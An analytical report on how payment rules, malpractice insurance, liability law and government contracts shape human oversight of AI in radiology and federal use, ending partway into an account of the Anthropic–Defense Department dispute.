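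In a roadmap published in November 2026, CMS proposed to start with lower-risk uses and let software act more independently where the evidence supports it. Congress could act faster on price through the Health Tech Investment Act, which would place FDA-authorized software services in New Technology APCs for at least five years, using cost data from manufacturers. Neither the House nor the Senate version had left committee by July 2026.

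### Claims for radiology AI, 2018 to 2023

*Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*, by Morton, describes a study of how often Medicare paid radiologists for AI services. Joshua Liao of the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center and colleagues searched fee-for-service claims from 2018 to 2023 for the CPT codes of 23 software services that Medicare had approved for payment at some point in those years. Radiologists had submitted claims for 83,392 of these services. Medicare paid $8 million for 39,535 of them (47.4%) and refused the other 43,857, which would have brought radiologists another $16.4 million.

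The "one-third" in Morton's headline applies only to 2023. Subtracting the figures for 2018 and 2023 from the totals shows a much higher rate in between:

| Period | Services submitted | Services paid | Share paid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 1,507 | 424 | 28.1% |
| 2019–2022 | 28,299 | 22,097 | 78.1% |
| 2023 | 53,586 | 17,014 | 31.8% |
| Whole period | 83,392 | 39,535 | 47.4% |

Medicare refused 68.2% of the services submitted in 2023, based on the counts for that year. Morton gives 52.6%, which is the figure for the whole period. Radiologists submitted nearly twice as many services in 2023 as in the previous four years combined, yet Medicare paid for fewer than it had in those four years. The mix of services, the billing or the contractors' decisions must have changed.

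Liao's team could not identify the reasons for refusal from the claims data. The researchers criticized Medicare's reliance on a patchwork of national and local coverage determinations, which is a plausible cause. The law firm Akin notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* that early users of an AI service often cannot tell whether Medicare will consider it reasonable and necessary. But some of the refusals may have been for ordinary billing errors. The figures are evidence that payment for AI is uncertain, but nothing in them indicates that Medicare refused these claims because no physician had interpreted the result.

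Software that estimates blood flow through the coronary arteries from a CT scan accounted for 35,845 paid services over six years, about 91% of the total, and $7.8 million of the $8 million. All the other services together accounted for 3,690. HeartFlow's version of the software had an early advantage because CMS set a national price for its temporary code, which Discoveries in Health Policy (2021) described as very rare for codes of that type.

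The study has little bearing on IDx-DR because Liao's team counted claims from radiologists, and diabetic patients are more likely to have their eyes screened at a primary care or diabetes clinic. Even if some radiologists billed for 92229, they could have been paid for at most those 3,690 services. The national price that CMS set in 2022 made payment more predictable, but determining whether it led many clinics to adopt the software would require claims from other specialties.

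### What Medicare's payments did for mammography software

Medicare's earlier experience with mammograms shows that payment can also spread software that does patients little good. In the 1990s companies developed computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to examine. In early trials, radiologists performed better with the software than without it. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare began paying for it in 2001. A radiologist who used it received about $7 more for each screening mammogram. By 2010, Mousa reports, radiologists were using it for about 74% of mammograms in the United States.

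The results in ordinary clinics were much worse than in the trials. Researchers analyzed about 430,000 screening mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 from 200,000 women at 43 clinics in three states. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, physicians performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer than before. This was a small group of clinics, and they chose whether to adopt the software, but several other large studies found similar results.

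Another review covered ten trials of the software and seventeen studies of double reading, in which a second clinician reads every mammogram. The software did not raise the cancer detection rate and caused clinics to call back about 10% more patients. A second human reader found more cancers and slightly reduced callbacks. The software may have done worse partly because radiologists relied too heavily on its marks. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018, after seventeen years.

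Medicare also paid for a radiologist to read the mammogram, with or without the software. The $7 therefore rewarded clinics for adding software to a physician's work and gave them no reason to replace the physician. Clinics received it whether or not the radiologist found more cancers. The extra money probably helped the software spread, since use became common after the payment began, but encouraging trial results and the FDA's approval also gave radiologists reason to use it.

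### How much does payment explain?

Clinics' use of software only partly follows what Medicare pays for, which suggests that payment is not the main influence on adoption.

| Software | Separate Medicare payment | Use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-aided detection for mammograms | About $7 per screening, 2001 to 2018 | About 74% of US mammograms by 2010 | Mousa |
| Coronary blood flow from CT | Yes | 35,845 paid services by radiologists, 2018–2023 | Morton |
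| Other radiology AI services in the claims study | Approved at some point | 3,690 paid services by radiologists, 2018–2023 | Morton |
| Radiology AI in general | Usually none | An estimated 48% of radiologists used some AI in 2024 | Mousa |

The other services in the claims study show that approval for payment is not enough to make software widely used, though approved services are an unreliable source of income if Medicare often refuses to pay for them. The last row shows that separate payment is not always necessary. Since so few radiology algorithms have a permanent CPT code, many radiologists who use AI probably use products for which Medicare pays nothing extra. A hospital may still buy a tool that saves time or helps radiologists reach urgent cases sooner. These comparisons are rough because the products also differ in usefulness and price, and because claims do not record software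 that hospitals use without billing for it.

Mousa gives several other reasons why AI has not replaced radiologists. One is that many products perform worse outside the setting where their makers tested them. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from other hospitals. Among the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one hospital. Most products also look for a single condition, and about 60% deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of the images American radiologists read. A hospital that doubts whether a product will work on its own patients has good reason not to let it read images alone, even if Medicare would pay.

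The FDA must authorize a tool to work without a physician before anyone can bill for that use. A hospital cannot bill for an autonomous chest X-ray reading, for example, if the FDA has authorized the software only to assist a radiologist. Mousa writes that the maker must also seek new approval after retraining a model, so products on the market lag behind the best available ones. For most kinds of scan, then, changing Medicare's fees would not be enough to produce autonomous readings. Another obstacle is that malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed.

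Radiologists' other duties are a weaker explanation for slow adoption. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising examinations, talking to other clinicians and teaching. This helps to explain why hospitals would still need radiologists if software read the images, but not why hospitals have been slow to let software read them. The 36% figure may also be too low for radiologists who work remotely and do little except read scans.

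Payment most clearly affects the choice between assistive and autonomous software when both would be legal and accurate enough. A hospital that keeps a radiologist in the process can collect the interpretation fee and sometimes a separate payment for the software. If it let software read alone, it would lose the interpretation fee and need a code like 92229 to replace it. CMS would have to price that code without any physician work to count. Mousa argues that a hospital would seek exceptions to the usual billing and credentialing rules only if it expected large savings.

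Better software would weaken the objection about performance, and models that handle many conditions at once could cover more of a radiologist's cases. But better software would not change the fee formula or the terms of an existing FDA authorization, so payment rules are likely to matter more as the software improves. The ECG is an early example. Computers have read ECGs for decades and the physician requirement remains, although state laws on medical practice and physicians' own caution may also have kept physicians involved.

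## Checking whether liability insurance covers unsupervised AI

A hospital that lets software read scans alone gives up the interpretation fee and may also lose liability coverage for those readings. If the software misses a tumor, the patient can sue the hospital, and the insurer may refuse to pay because no physician looked at the scan. Whether the insurer can refuse depends on the policy's wording, which varies by insurer.

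### How professional liability cover works

Professional liability insurance pays when a client or patient claims that a professional's mistake caused harm. Physicians and hospitals call it malpractice insurance. The policyholder pays a premium in advance. If a patient sues, the insurer normally provides the lawyers and pays any settlement or judgment up to the policy's limits. Policies often have one limit for each claim and another for the whole year.

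Many of these policies are "claims-made", meaning they cover claims patients make during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. A radiology department could therefore adopt an AI tool under a policy that does not mention AI, then be sued over the tool two years later under a renewal that excludes AI.

Only some states require physicians to carry liability insurance. Oregon and Idaho require it of most lawyers in private practice, but most states leave the choice to the lawyer. Physicians usually need it anyway, because hospitals and health plans ask for proof of cover before letting them treat patients. Going uninsured is especially risky in diagnosis, because diagnostic errors account for about a third of all malpractice payouts in the United States, according to Mousa, and patients often sue radiologists. Some large hospital systems insure themselves by setting money aside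 for claims. They could decide to cover autonomous AI the same way, at least up to the point where an outside insurer takes over.

Breaking an insurer's condition can cost more than losing Medicare's $8.35 for an ECG reading, because a single uninsured lawsuit can cost millions. But the insurer may have no reason to ask who reads the scans until a patient makes a claim, and many injured patients never do.

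### A clause that requires a physician's review

Mousa's widely read 2025 article quotes a clause that would work as an oversight rule: "Coverage applies solely to interpretations reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician". The clause also denies indemnity for diagnoses that software makes on its own. A hospital whose policy had this clause would have no cover for an autonomous reading, even if the FDA had authorized the software to work alone and Medicare paid for the reading.

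"Reviewed and authenticated" describes two acts. A signature authenticates a report, but an insurer could still dispute that the physician reviewed the scan. Lawyers in a malpractice case can examine a single reading closely, including any computer record of when the physician opened the image. A lawsuit is therefore more likely than a routine Medicare audit to reveal that a physician signed without properly reviewing the scan.

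Mousa writes that standard contracts now often include language of this kind, but names no insurer or policy form that uses it. The article's only named example is the insurer W. R. Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion, which is for other types of insurance. A hospital can look for wording like the quoted clause in its own policy, but the clause is weak evidence of how many malpractice policies contain such a term.

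### The Berkley and ISO exclusions

Berkley wrote its exclusion for three types of policy, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's leaders over how they run it. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers mistakes in professional services, and fiduciary insurance covers the people who manage employee benefit plans. E&O is the closest of the three to malpractice insurance, but physicians and hospitals normally buy medical malpractice cover on separate policy forms, so lawyers and consultants have more reason than they do to check for Berkley's wording.

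Berkley's exclusion applies to claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Policyholder Pulse, a blog for companies that buy insurance, lists further exclusions for statements about AI, alleged violations of AI laws and demands that a company investigate AI risks. Berkley also excludes a policyholder's failure to recognize content that someone else made with AI, so an accountant who overlooks a client's AI-forged invoice might not be covered. Its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that makes inferences toward an explicit or implicit objective, so an insurer could argue that even the older programs that interpret ECGs are AI.

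The other widely discussed exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts standard forms for insurers to adopt. ISO issued three optional endorsements, which are pages an insurer attaches to a policy to change its terms. All three modify general liability insurance, which covers accidents and similar business risks, such as a visitor's fall. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of each. In these forms, "personal and advertising injury" means harms such as defamation and invasion of privacy.

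| Wording | Type of insurance | Claims it excludes | Does a person's review preserve cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause quoted by Mousa | Malpractice | Diagnoses by software alone | Yes |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | D&O, E&O and fiduciary | Claims arising from any use, deployment or development of AI | No |
| ISO form CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from generative AI | Verisk describes no such exception |
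| ISO form CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B | Personal and advertising injury from generative AI | No |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage from generative AI | Verisk describes no such exception |

CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), has one sentence stating the exclusion and one giving a definition. The definition covers any machine-learning system that learns from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". A language model that drafts radiology reports clearly qualifies. An ECG program built from hand-written criteria probably does not, because it was not trained on data. Software that screens retinal photographs is a harder case, because it was trained on data but lawyers could argue over whether a finding of "disease detected" is a "response". American courts tend to resolve such ambiguities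 against the insurer that wrote the policy, though the policyholder may have to sue first.

Other insurers have gone further. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026), by two Haynes Boone lawyers who represent policyholders, quotes one exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. The exclusion removes cover for defense costs as well as damages. If a surgeon's policy had this wording and the surgeon used AI to transcribe the notes of an operation, the insurer might try to apply the exclusion to a claim about the operation itself.

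Of these wordings, only the clause Mousa quotes gives a hospital an incentive to keep a physician in the process. A broad exclusion applies whether or not someone reviews the AI's work, so it encourages a business to avoid AI or buy cover elsewhere but gives it little reason to add a reviewer. Review could still help in a dispute, because a physician who reached the diagnosis independently could argue that the claim did not arise from the software.

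The ISO forms matter more to the makers of medical software than to the physicians who use it. A patient's claim over a misread scan would normally fall under the hospital's malpractice policy, whereas CG 35 08 modifies the coverage a business buys for injuries caused by its products. A software maker whose policy includes this form may have promised to reimburse hospitals for the software's mistakes without having insurance to pay for those reimbursements.

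### How many policies exclude AI

Insurance regulation in the United States is mostly up to the states. An insurer licensed in a state, called an "admitted" insurer, generally has to file its policy forms with the state's insurance department and get many of them approved. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked for permission to exclude AI from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which relies on reporting by The Information. State regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. AIG, Great American and Berkley also filed requests, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

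These approvals allow insurers to use an exclusion but do not require it. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The best available count comes from *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), which in August reported 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force. A month later, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the ISO exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies. The United States has millions of businesses, so these figures suggest that the exclusions were still uncommon, unless the records left out many insurers.

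About 82% of US property and casualty policies use ISO forms, according to a law firm's estimate cited by PYMNTS. That figure covers ISO forms of every kind, and an optional endorsement may be on very few of those policies. Adoption could still be quick. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) noted in May that some insurers had not adopted the exclusions, but it told policyholders to expect them to become more standard.

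Most insurers' policies do not mention AI, according to a think tank's report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that traditional policies may cover AI losses because they do not exclude them. A hospital has reason to be cautious about relying on this for autonomous readings. Malpractice policies generally cover the professional services of the people and organizations they name, and an insurer could argue that a reading made by software alone is not such a service. That argument is harder to make if a physician signed the report.

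A hospital checking its policy should read the endorsements first, then the definitions of AI and of professional services. It should also look for an exclusion of liabilities it has taken on by contract, because the policy may not cover a promise to reimburse a software vendor. If the policy doesn't mention AI, the safest course is to describe the intended use to the insurer, including whether anyone will review each case, and ask for written confirmation of whether the policy covers it. The hospital has to repeat these checks at each renewal.

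### One fault, many claims

Insurers' main worries about AI are that they have little experience to help them estimate how often it will cause losses, and that a single fault may cause many losses at once. Mousa reports that malpractice insurers consider catastrophic payouts more likely from software than from a physician because a broken algorithm can harm many patients.

That matters even if software makes no more mistakes than physicians do. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim over a misread image. The insurer should expect ten claims a year, costing $10 million. If different physicians make the mistakes independently, it will get more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. Suppose instead that all the clinics use the same software, which has a 1% chance per year of developing a fault that leads to a claim at every clinic.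 The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. Premiums that easily cover the physicians' independent mistakes could leave the insurer bankrupt when the clinics share software.

A physician who examines every image can catch some of the errors a faulty AI makes before they harm anyone, which gives the insurer a reason to require review. If the physician signs off without properly examining the images, the insurer is still exposed to the same year of heavy losses.

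Newer models make pricing even harder. Mosaic Insurance told the Financial Times that the output of large language models was too unpredictable, according to Tom's Hardware. Lawsuits are also increasing. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found 137% more AI-related lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024. The two largest categories it mentions are patent claims (11.9%) and copyright claims (11.2%), so the increase is weak evidence of how often AI harms patients.

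Insurers also make money by accepting risk, and an exclusion can lead to a new product. About a decade ago, after businesses argued successfully that their ordinary policies covered cyberattacks, insurers excluded such attacks and sold separate cyber policies. Lam defends exclusions, arguing that without them an insurer might refuse the customer altogether. McMullin expects some insurers to hold back from excluding AI, because businesses that use it everywhere would find such a policy less attractive, and others to cover the risk for a higher premium. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by finding cover for businesses, so it has an interest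 in that cover being available.

### Cover for AI that works alone

Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). This is evidence that at least one malpractice insurer will cover a company whose software does a physician's task. Anderson took it as a possible sign that technology companies will accept a share of the liability. The article does not name the insurer or give the policy's limits, and it is unclear whether coverage depends on human review. Renewing a prescription that a clinician has already written is also less risky than making a first diagnosis.

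A software maker can also agree to cover the loss. Digital Diagnostics sells IDx-DR with a product liability policy and an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the clinic. According to Mousa, the company pays for damages traceable to the software's misclassification, but only if the clinic keeps to the FDA label's limits on patients and photographs.

The clinic is still responsible for its own mistakes, such as screening a patient who already has retinopathy or failing to act on a positive result. The patient can still sue the clinic, which then has to recover the money from the maker. A clinic should therefore check whether the maker's indemnity covers legal costs and whether the maker has the insurance or assets to pay. An indemnity is easier to give for IDx-DR than for a general-purpose model because its label limits it to one disease and a narrow group of patients.

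A third possibility is a separate policy for AI liability. Munich Re and startups including Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker sell these policies, with limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS. Rosanes reported that in August 2026 no admitted insurer offered a product to replace the cover that generative AI exclusions remove. A buyer may therefore have to use a non-admitted insurer, and state guarantee funds generally do not pay claims if such an insurer fails.

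Besides the limits and premiums, a hospital needs to know the insurer's conditions. The insurer may require tests of the software before it offers cover, monitoring afterward, or a person's review of certain cases. A policy that requires a physician to approve every result covers only assistive AI. If the insurer accepts testing in place of review, that removes one obstacle to autonomous use.

### Who should be liable

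AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) states that under current US malpractice law, physicians remain responsible for negligence whether or not they used AI, and that no federal statute divides responsibility between physician and software in all cases. Hospitals may also be liable. Anderson said that in most states the health care provider is the liable party when an AI tool harms a patient.

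In a 2025 submission on federal AI policy, the American Medical Association (AMA) asked for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors, saying that concern about liability made physicians hesitate to adopt AI. Its October 2026 framework gave physicians, developers and health care organizations separate responsibilities. The AMA argued that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

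In the framework, the AMA also criticized vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). An indemnity can favor either party. Digital Diagnostics promises to reimburse its customers, but a vendor with more bargaining power may make the hospital promise to reimburse the vendor. The AMA presumably objects to the second kind of clause.

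In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. If an organization requires a particular AI product, the AMA would hold that organization or the vendor responsible for harmful errors.

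The effect of such a law on oversight would depend on what "as intended" means. The intended use of an assistive tool includes a physician's review, so a physician who signed its output without reviewing it should not qualify for protection. A looser law that protected anyone who followed the software's advice would remove one of the main reasons to check that advice. The AMA has a good argument that physicians should not pay for faults they could not detect, such as a recommendation based on laboratory results missing from the record. But the AMA represents physicians, and its proposal would move costs from them to others.

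Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring their systems' performance, because hospitals may not be able to see why an opaque system fails. They are especially worried about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who will control the agents and answer for them. AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, has asked the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements disproportionate to a product's risk.

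Developers have often used contracts to leave the risk with physicians. Bettelheim reports that the developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful death case because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. A physician's review can therefore protect a developer in court even if it does little for the patient. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC that software companies usually have little exposure in malpractice cases and will probably be able to protect themselves further. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis sees courts moving the other way and holding companies responsible for the AI they design, train and deploy, but he was describing AI cases in general, so Sheppard's account is probably the better guide to malpractice for now.

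Developers of autonomous software have a harder time using this defense because they cannot easily claim that a physician made the final decision. Some of the liability therefore shifts toward them even without a new law, which may give developers a reason to sell a capable product as assistive.

### Physicians who overrule the software

Physicians' legal risk also affects how they review AI output. In a randomized study published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked people to judge radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants were more likely to find the radiologist liable if AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist disagreed, according to AJMC. Bernstein suggests that people overestimate AI's accuracy, which makes a physician who contradicts it look more careless.

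This is a problem for any rule that relies on a physician's independent judgment. A useful reviewer has to reject some of the software's findings, and will sometimes be wrong to do so. If jurors punish those mistakes more harshly than others, a cautious physician will accept doubtful warnings and order more follow-up tests. *The new malpractice frontier* (Medical Economics, 2025) points out that the standard of care, the level of skill the law expects, may come to include using AI, so a physician who ignores it altogether may also be liable.

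Participants were less likely to side with the patient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. In another study, published in Nature Health, jurors looked more favorably on a radiologist who had read the CT scan first without AI and then again with it. An insurer could require that practice in its policies or charge less to hospitals that follow it, though a second reading uses up some of the time the software was supposed to save. These studies measure decisions about hypothetical cases, and most real malpractice claims end without a verdict, so the effect on actual payouts may be smaller.

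### Insurers as regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can do part of a regulator's job. An insurer pays for its customers' accidents, so it wants them to have fewer. It can charge careful customers less, require safety measures, inspect the premises and refuse to cover the worst risks. It also receives claims from many customers, so it may learn which precautions work before a government agency does. For medical AI, an insurer could charge less to cover software that performs well and require a physician where the software is weak.

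*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States. It argues that an uninsured activity is effectively prohibited for many businesses. It criticizes insurers for "regulating by withdrawal", excluding AI from coverage when they could set standards for its safe use.

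The argument about prohibition is stronger for hospitals than for most businesses. A company that loses cover for its marketing chatbot can accept the risk and keep using it. Hospitals face larger claims, and the physicians who work there usually need cover to practice. CSIS cites regulators' approval of exclusions, but that doesn't show that businesses gave up AI as a result.

Other scholars doubt that insurers do much to regulate policyholders' conduct, even when they offer cover. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz make this argument about insurance in general in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the directors' and officers' insurance business and found that insurers did little to monitor how the companies they covered were run.

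There are several reasons to expect the same with AI. An insurer can protect itself with exclusions, low limits or higher premiums, all of which are cheaper than finding out how to make a hospital's software safer. If it pays for that research, competitors can copy the resulting requirements. A strict insurer may also lose customers to a lenient one. Because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, it has less reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more.

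Another weakness is that an insurer reviews the use of AI to avoid paying claims, which overlaps only partly with preventing harm. Errors that patients never discover cost it nothing. If a signed report makes a case easier to defend, the insurer may accept the signature whether or not the physician's review improves the diagnosis. Insurers would have a stronger reason to demand real checking if claims data showed that it prevented lawsuits, but they have little data on autonomous AI because few hospitals use it.

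## Reading government contracts and grants for human-oversight terms

A government agency that buys AI can require human oversight without a new law. The agency puts its terms in the solicitation (the public invitation to bid), and a supplier that wants the contract accepts them. If the supplier breaks a term, the agency may be able to refuse payment or end the contract for default. A supplier that bills while concealing the breach also risks a False Claims Act suit. The supplier often has to pass the terms on to its subcontractors, so the terms can apply to businesses that never dealt with the agency.

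A contract binds only the companies that accept it, and the agency can waive its own terms or drop them from the next contract. Labor-hour contracts also require people, but they do so through their pricing, by paying for the hours people work.

### What the White House requires of agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued two memoranda on AI on April 3, 2025. The first, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies use it for purposes such as diagnosing patients, deciding applications for federal benefits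 or assessing the risk that a prisoner will reoffend.

An agency cannot avoid these rules just by having an employee approve the output, because AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The agency can still argue that the output is not a principal basis for the decision, but if the use is on OMB's list, an official has to put that argument in writing.

Before using high-impact AI, the agency must test it and assess its likely effects. An employee who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The agency must also train operators, monitor the system's performance and provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", a phrase OMB does not define further. People affected by a decision must, "when appropriate", be able to get a timely human review and appeal.

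This wording does not require an employee to examine every case. An agency could argue that it is suitable for software to decide routine applications while employees review a sample and hear appeals. OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately, where waiting for a person's approval would be impracticable.

Agencies largely check their own compliance. They had a year, until April 2026, to document that they followed these practices, and they must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the Biden administration's memorandum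 also allowed waivers, but the explicit requirement to disclose them publicly is new. National security systems and small, short pilot programs are exempt.

M-25-21 binds agencies, so they have to use contracts to get what they need from suppliers. The memorandum itself puts no supplier's payment at risk, and OMB states that it creates no rights for the public. The second memorandum, M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers those purchases. If an agency's staff need activity logs or a way to stop a system in order to oversee it, the agency should ask for these in the solicitation. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors can struggle to reconcile AI guidance with the ordinary purchasing rules, especially in deciding when to assess risks.

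### What changed in 2026

The main change to federal AI contracts in 2026 concerned political neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI", and OMB's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies how to apply it. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. New contracts for large language models must require the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable. Vendors must supply their acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report violations. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

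OMB also told agencies to identify these requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", so that agencies can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The wording could also help the government in a False Claims Act case, although under *Escobar* a label alone does not make a requirement material. M-25-21 does not tell agencies to do the same for human review. A vendor therefore more clearly risks losing payment if its model is biased than if nobody checks the model's decisions.

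The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, proposed its own AI clause on March 6, 2026. The draft clause would have overridden the seller's terms of service on AI, including terms the government had already accepted, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). It would also have given the government a license to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose". A developer that prohibited certain uses in its standard terms could have lost those limits by selling through GSA.

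Suppliers objected, and GSA published a much narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's second analysis, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), reports that the new license covers only the purposes defined in the contract. The clause would apply only when a language model processes government data, and not when the model is part of a common product such as a word processor or is incidental to the purchase. Suppliers could not train models on the government's data, and they would have to favor models from American companies. Contractors would also have to pass obligations on to other companies according to whether those companies develop, host or adapt the model or deliver the finished product.

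The proposed clause also includes the neutrality requirement. A contractor that ignored a written notice of a violation could lose the contract and owe the cost of removing the system, up to a cap. The provisions that Crowell & Moring highlights cover data, ownership, neutrality and where models come from. None requires a person to review a model's output, so an agency that wants such a review would be wise to add its own term.

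### Work that agencies may not contract out

An older rule keeps some work inside the government. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government contracts, prohibits agencies from contracting out such functions. Examples include commanding troops, conducting criminal investigations and deciding agency policy. A contractor may gather information and give advice, but a government employee must make the decision.

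The rule does not mention AI, and its effect probably depends on who runs the software. If a company operated a system that granted or refused federal licenses, the company would be performing a governmental function, and using a model instead of staff should not change that. If the agency runs the model itself, it has bought a tool, and a rule about contractors applies less clearly. The definition still calls for employees, which is a good argument that an employee must make the decision. But Congress was distinguishing public from private workers, and the rule does not specify how closely an employee must examine a recommendation before adopting it.

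The official who requests a contract has to confirm in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. If that turns out to be wrong, the agency usually changes the contract or takes the work back. A supplier is therefore more likely to lose future work than money it has already earned.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

OMB's memoranda do not bind national security systems, so a contract can be an important limit on how the military uses AI. The AI company Anthropic's terms included two such limits. US defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

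According to the court record in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare was effectively a human-oversight term, since it was meant to prevent Claude from being used in combat without human control.

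Anthropic could not check whether the Department complied with the limits, because it could not see the Department's prompts. It also could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it, so the limits depended on the Department keeping its word.

In the fall of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data. The Department held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions.

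The word "lawful" leaves some limits in place. The military's own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. But the Department wrote that directive and can change it without a supplier's consent. Anthropic's terms would have still applied after a policy change, at least until the contract ended.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to put "any lawful use" into all its contracts for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise the Department would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

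Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. In early March the Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. It also canceled its contracts with the company, according to an order from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies stopped using Claude too.

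The Department had relied on two statutes, which sent Anthropic to two courts. Their rulings came a month apart:

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
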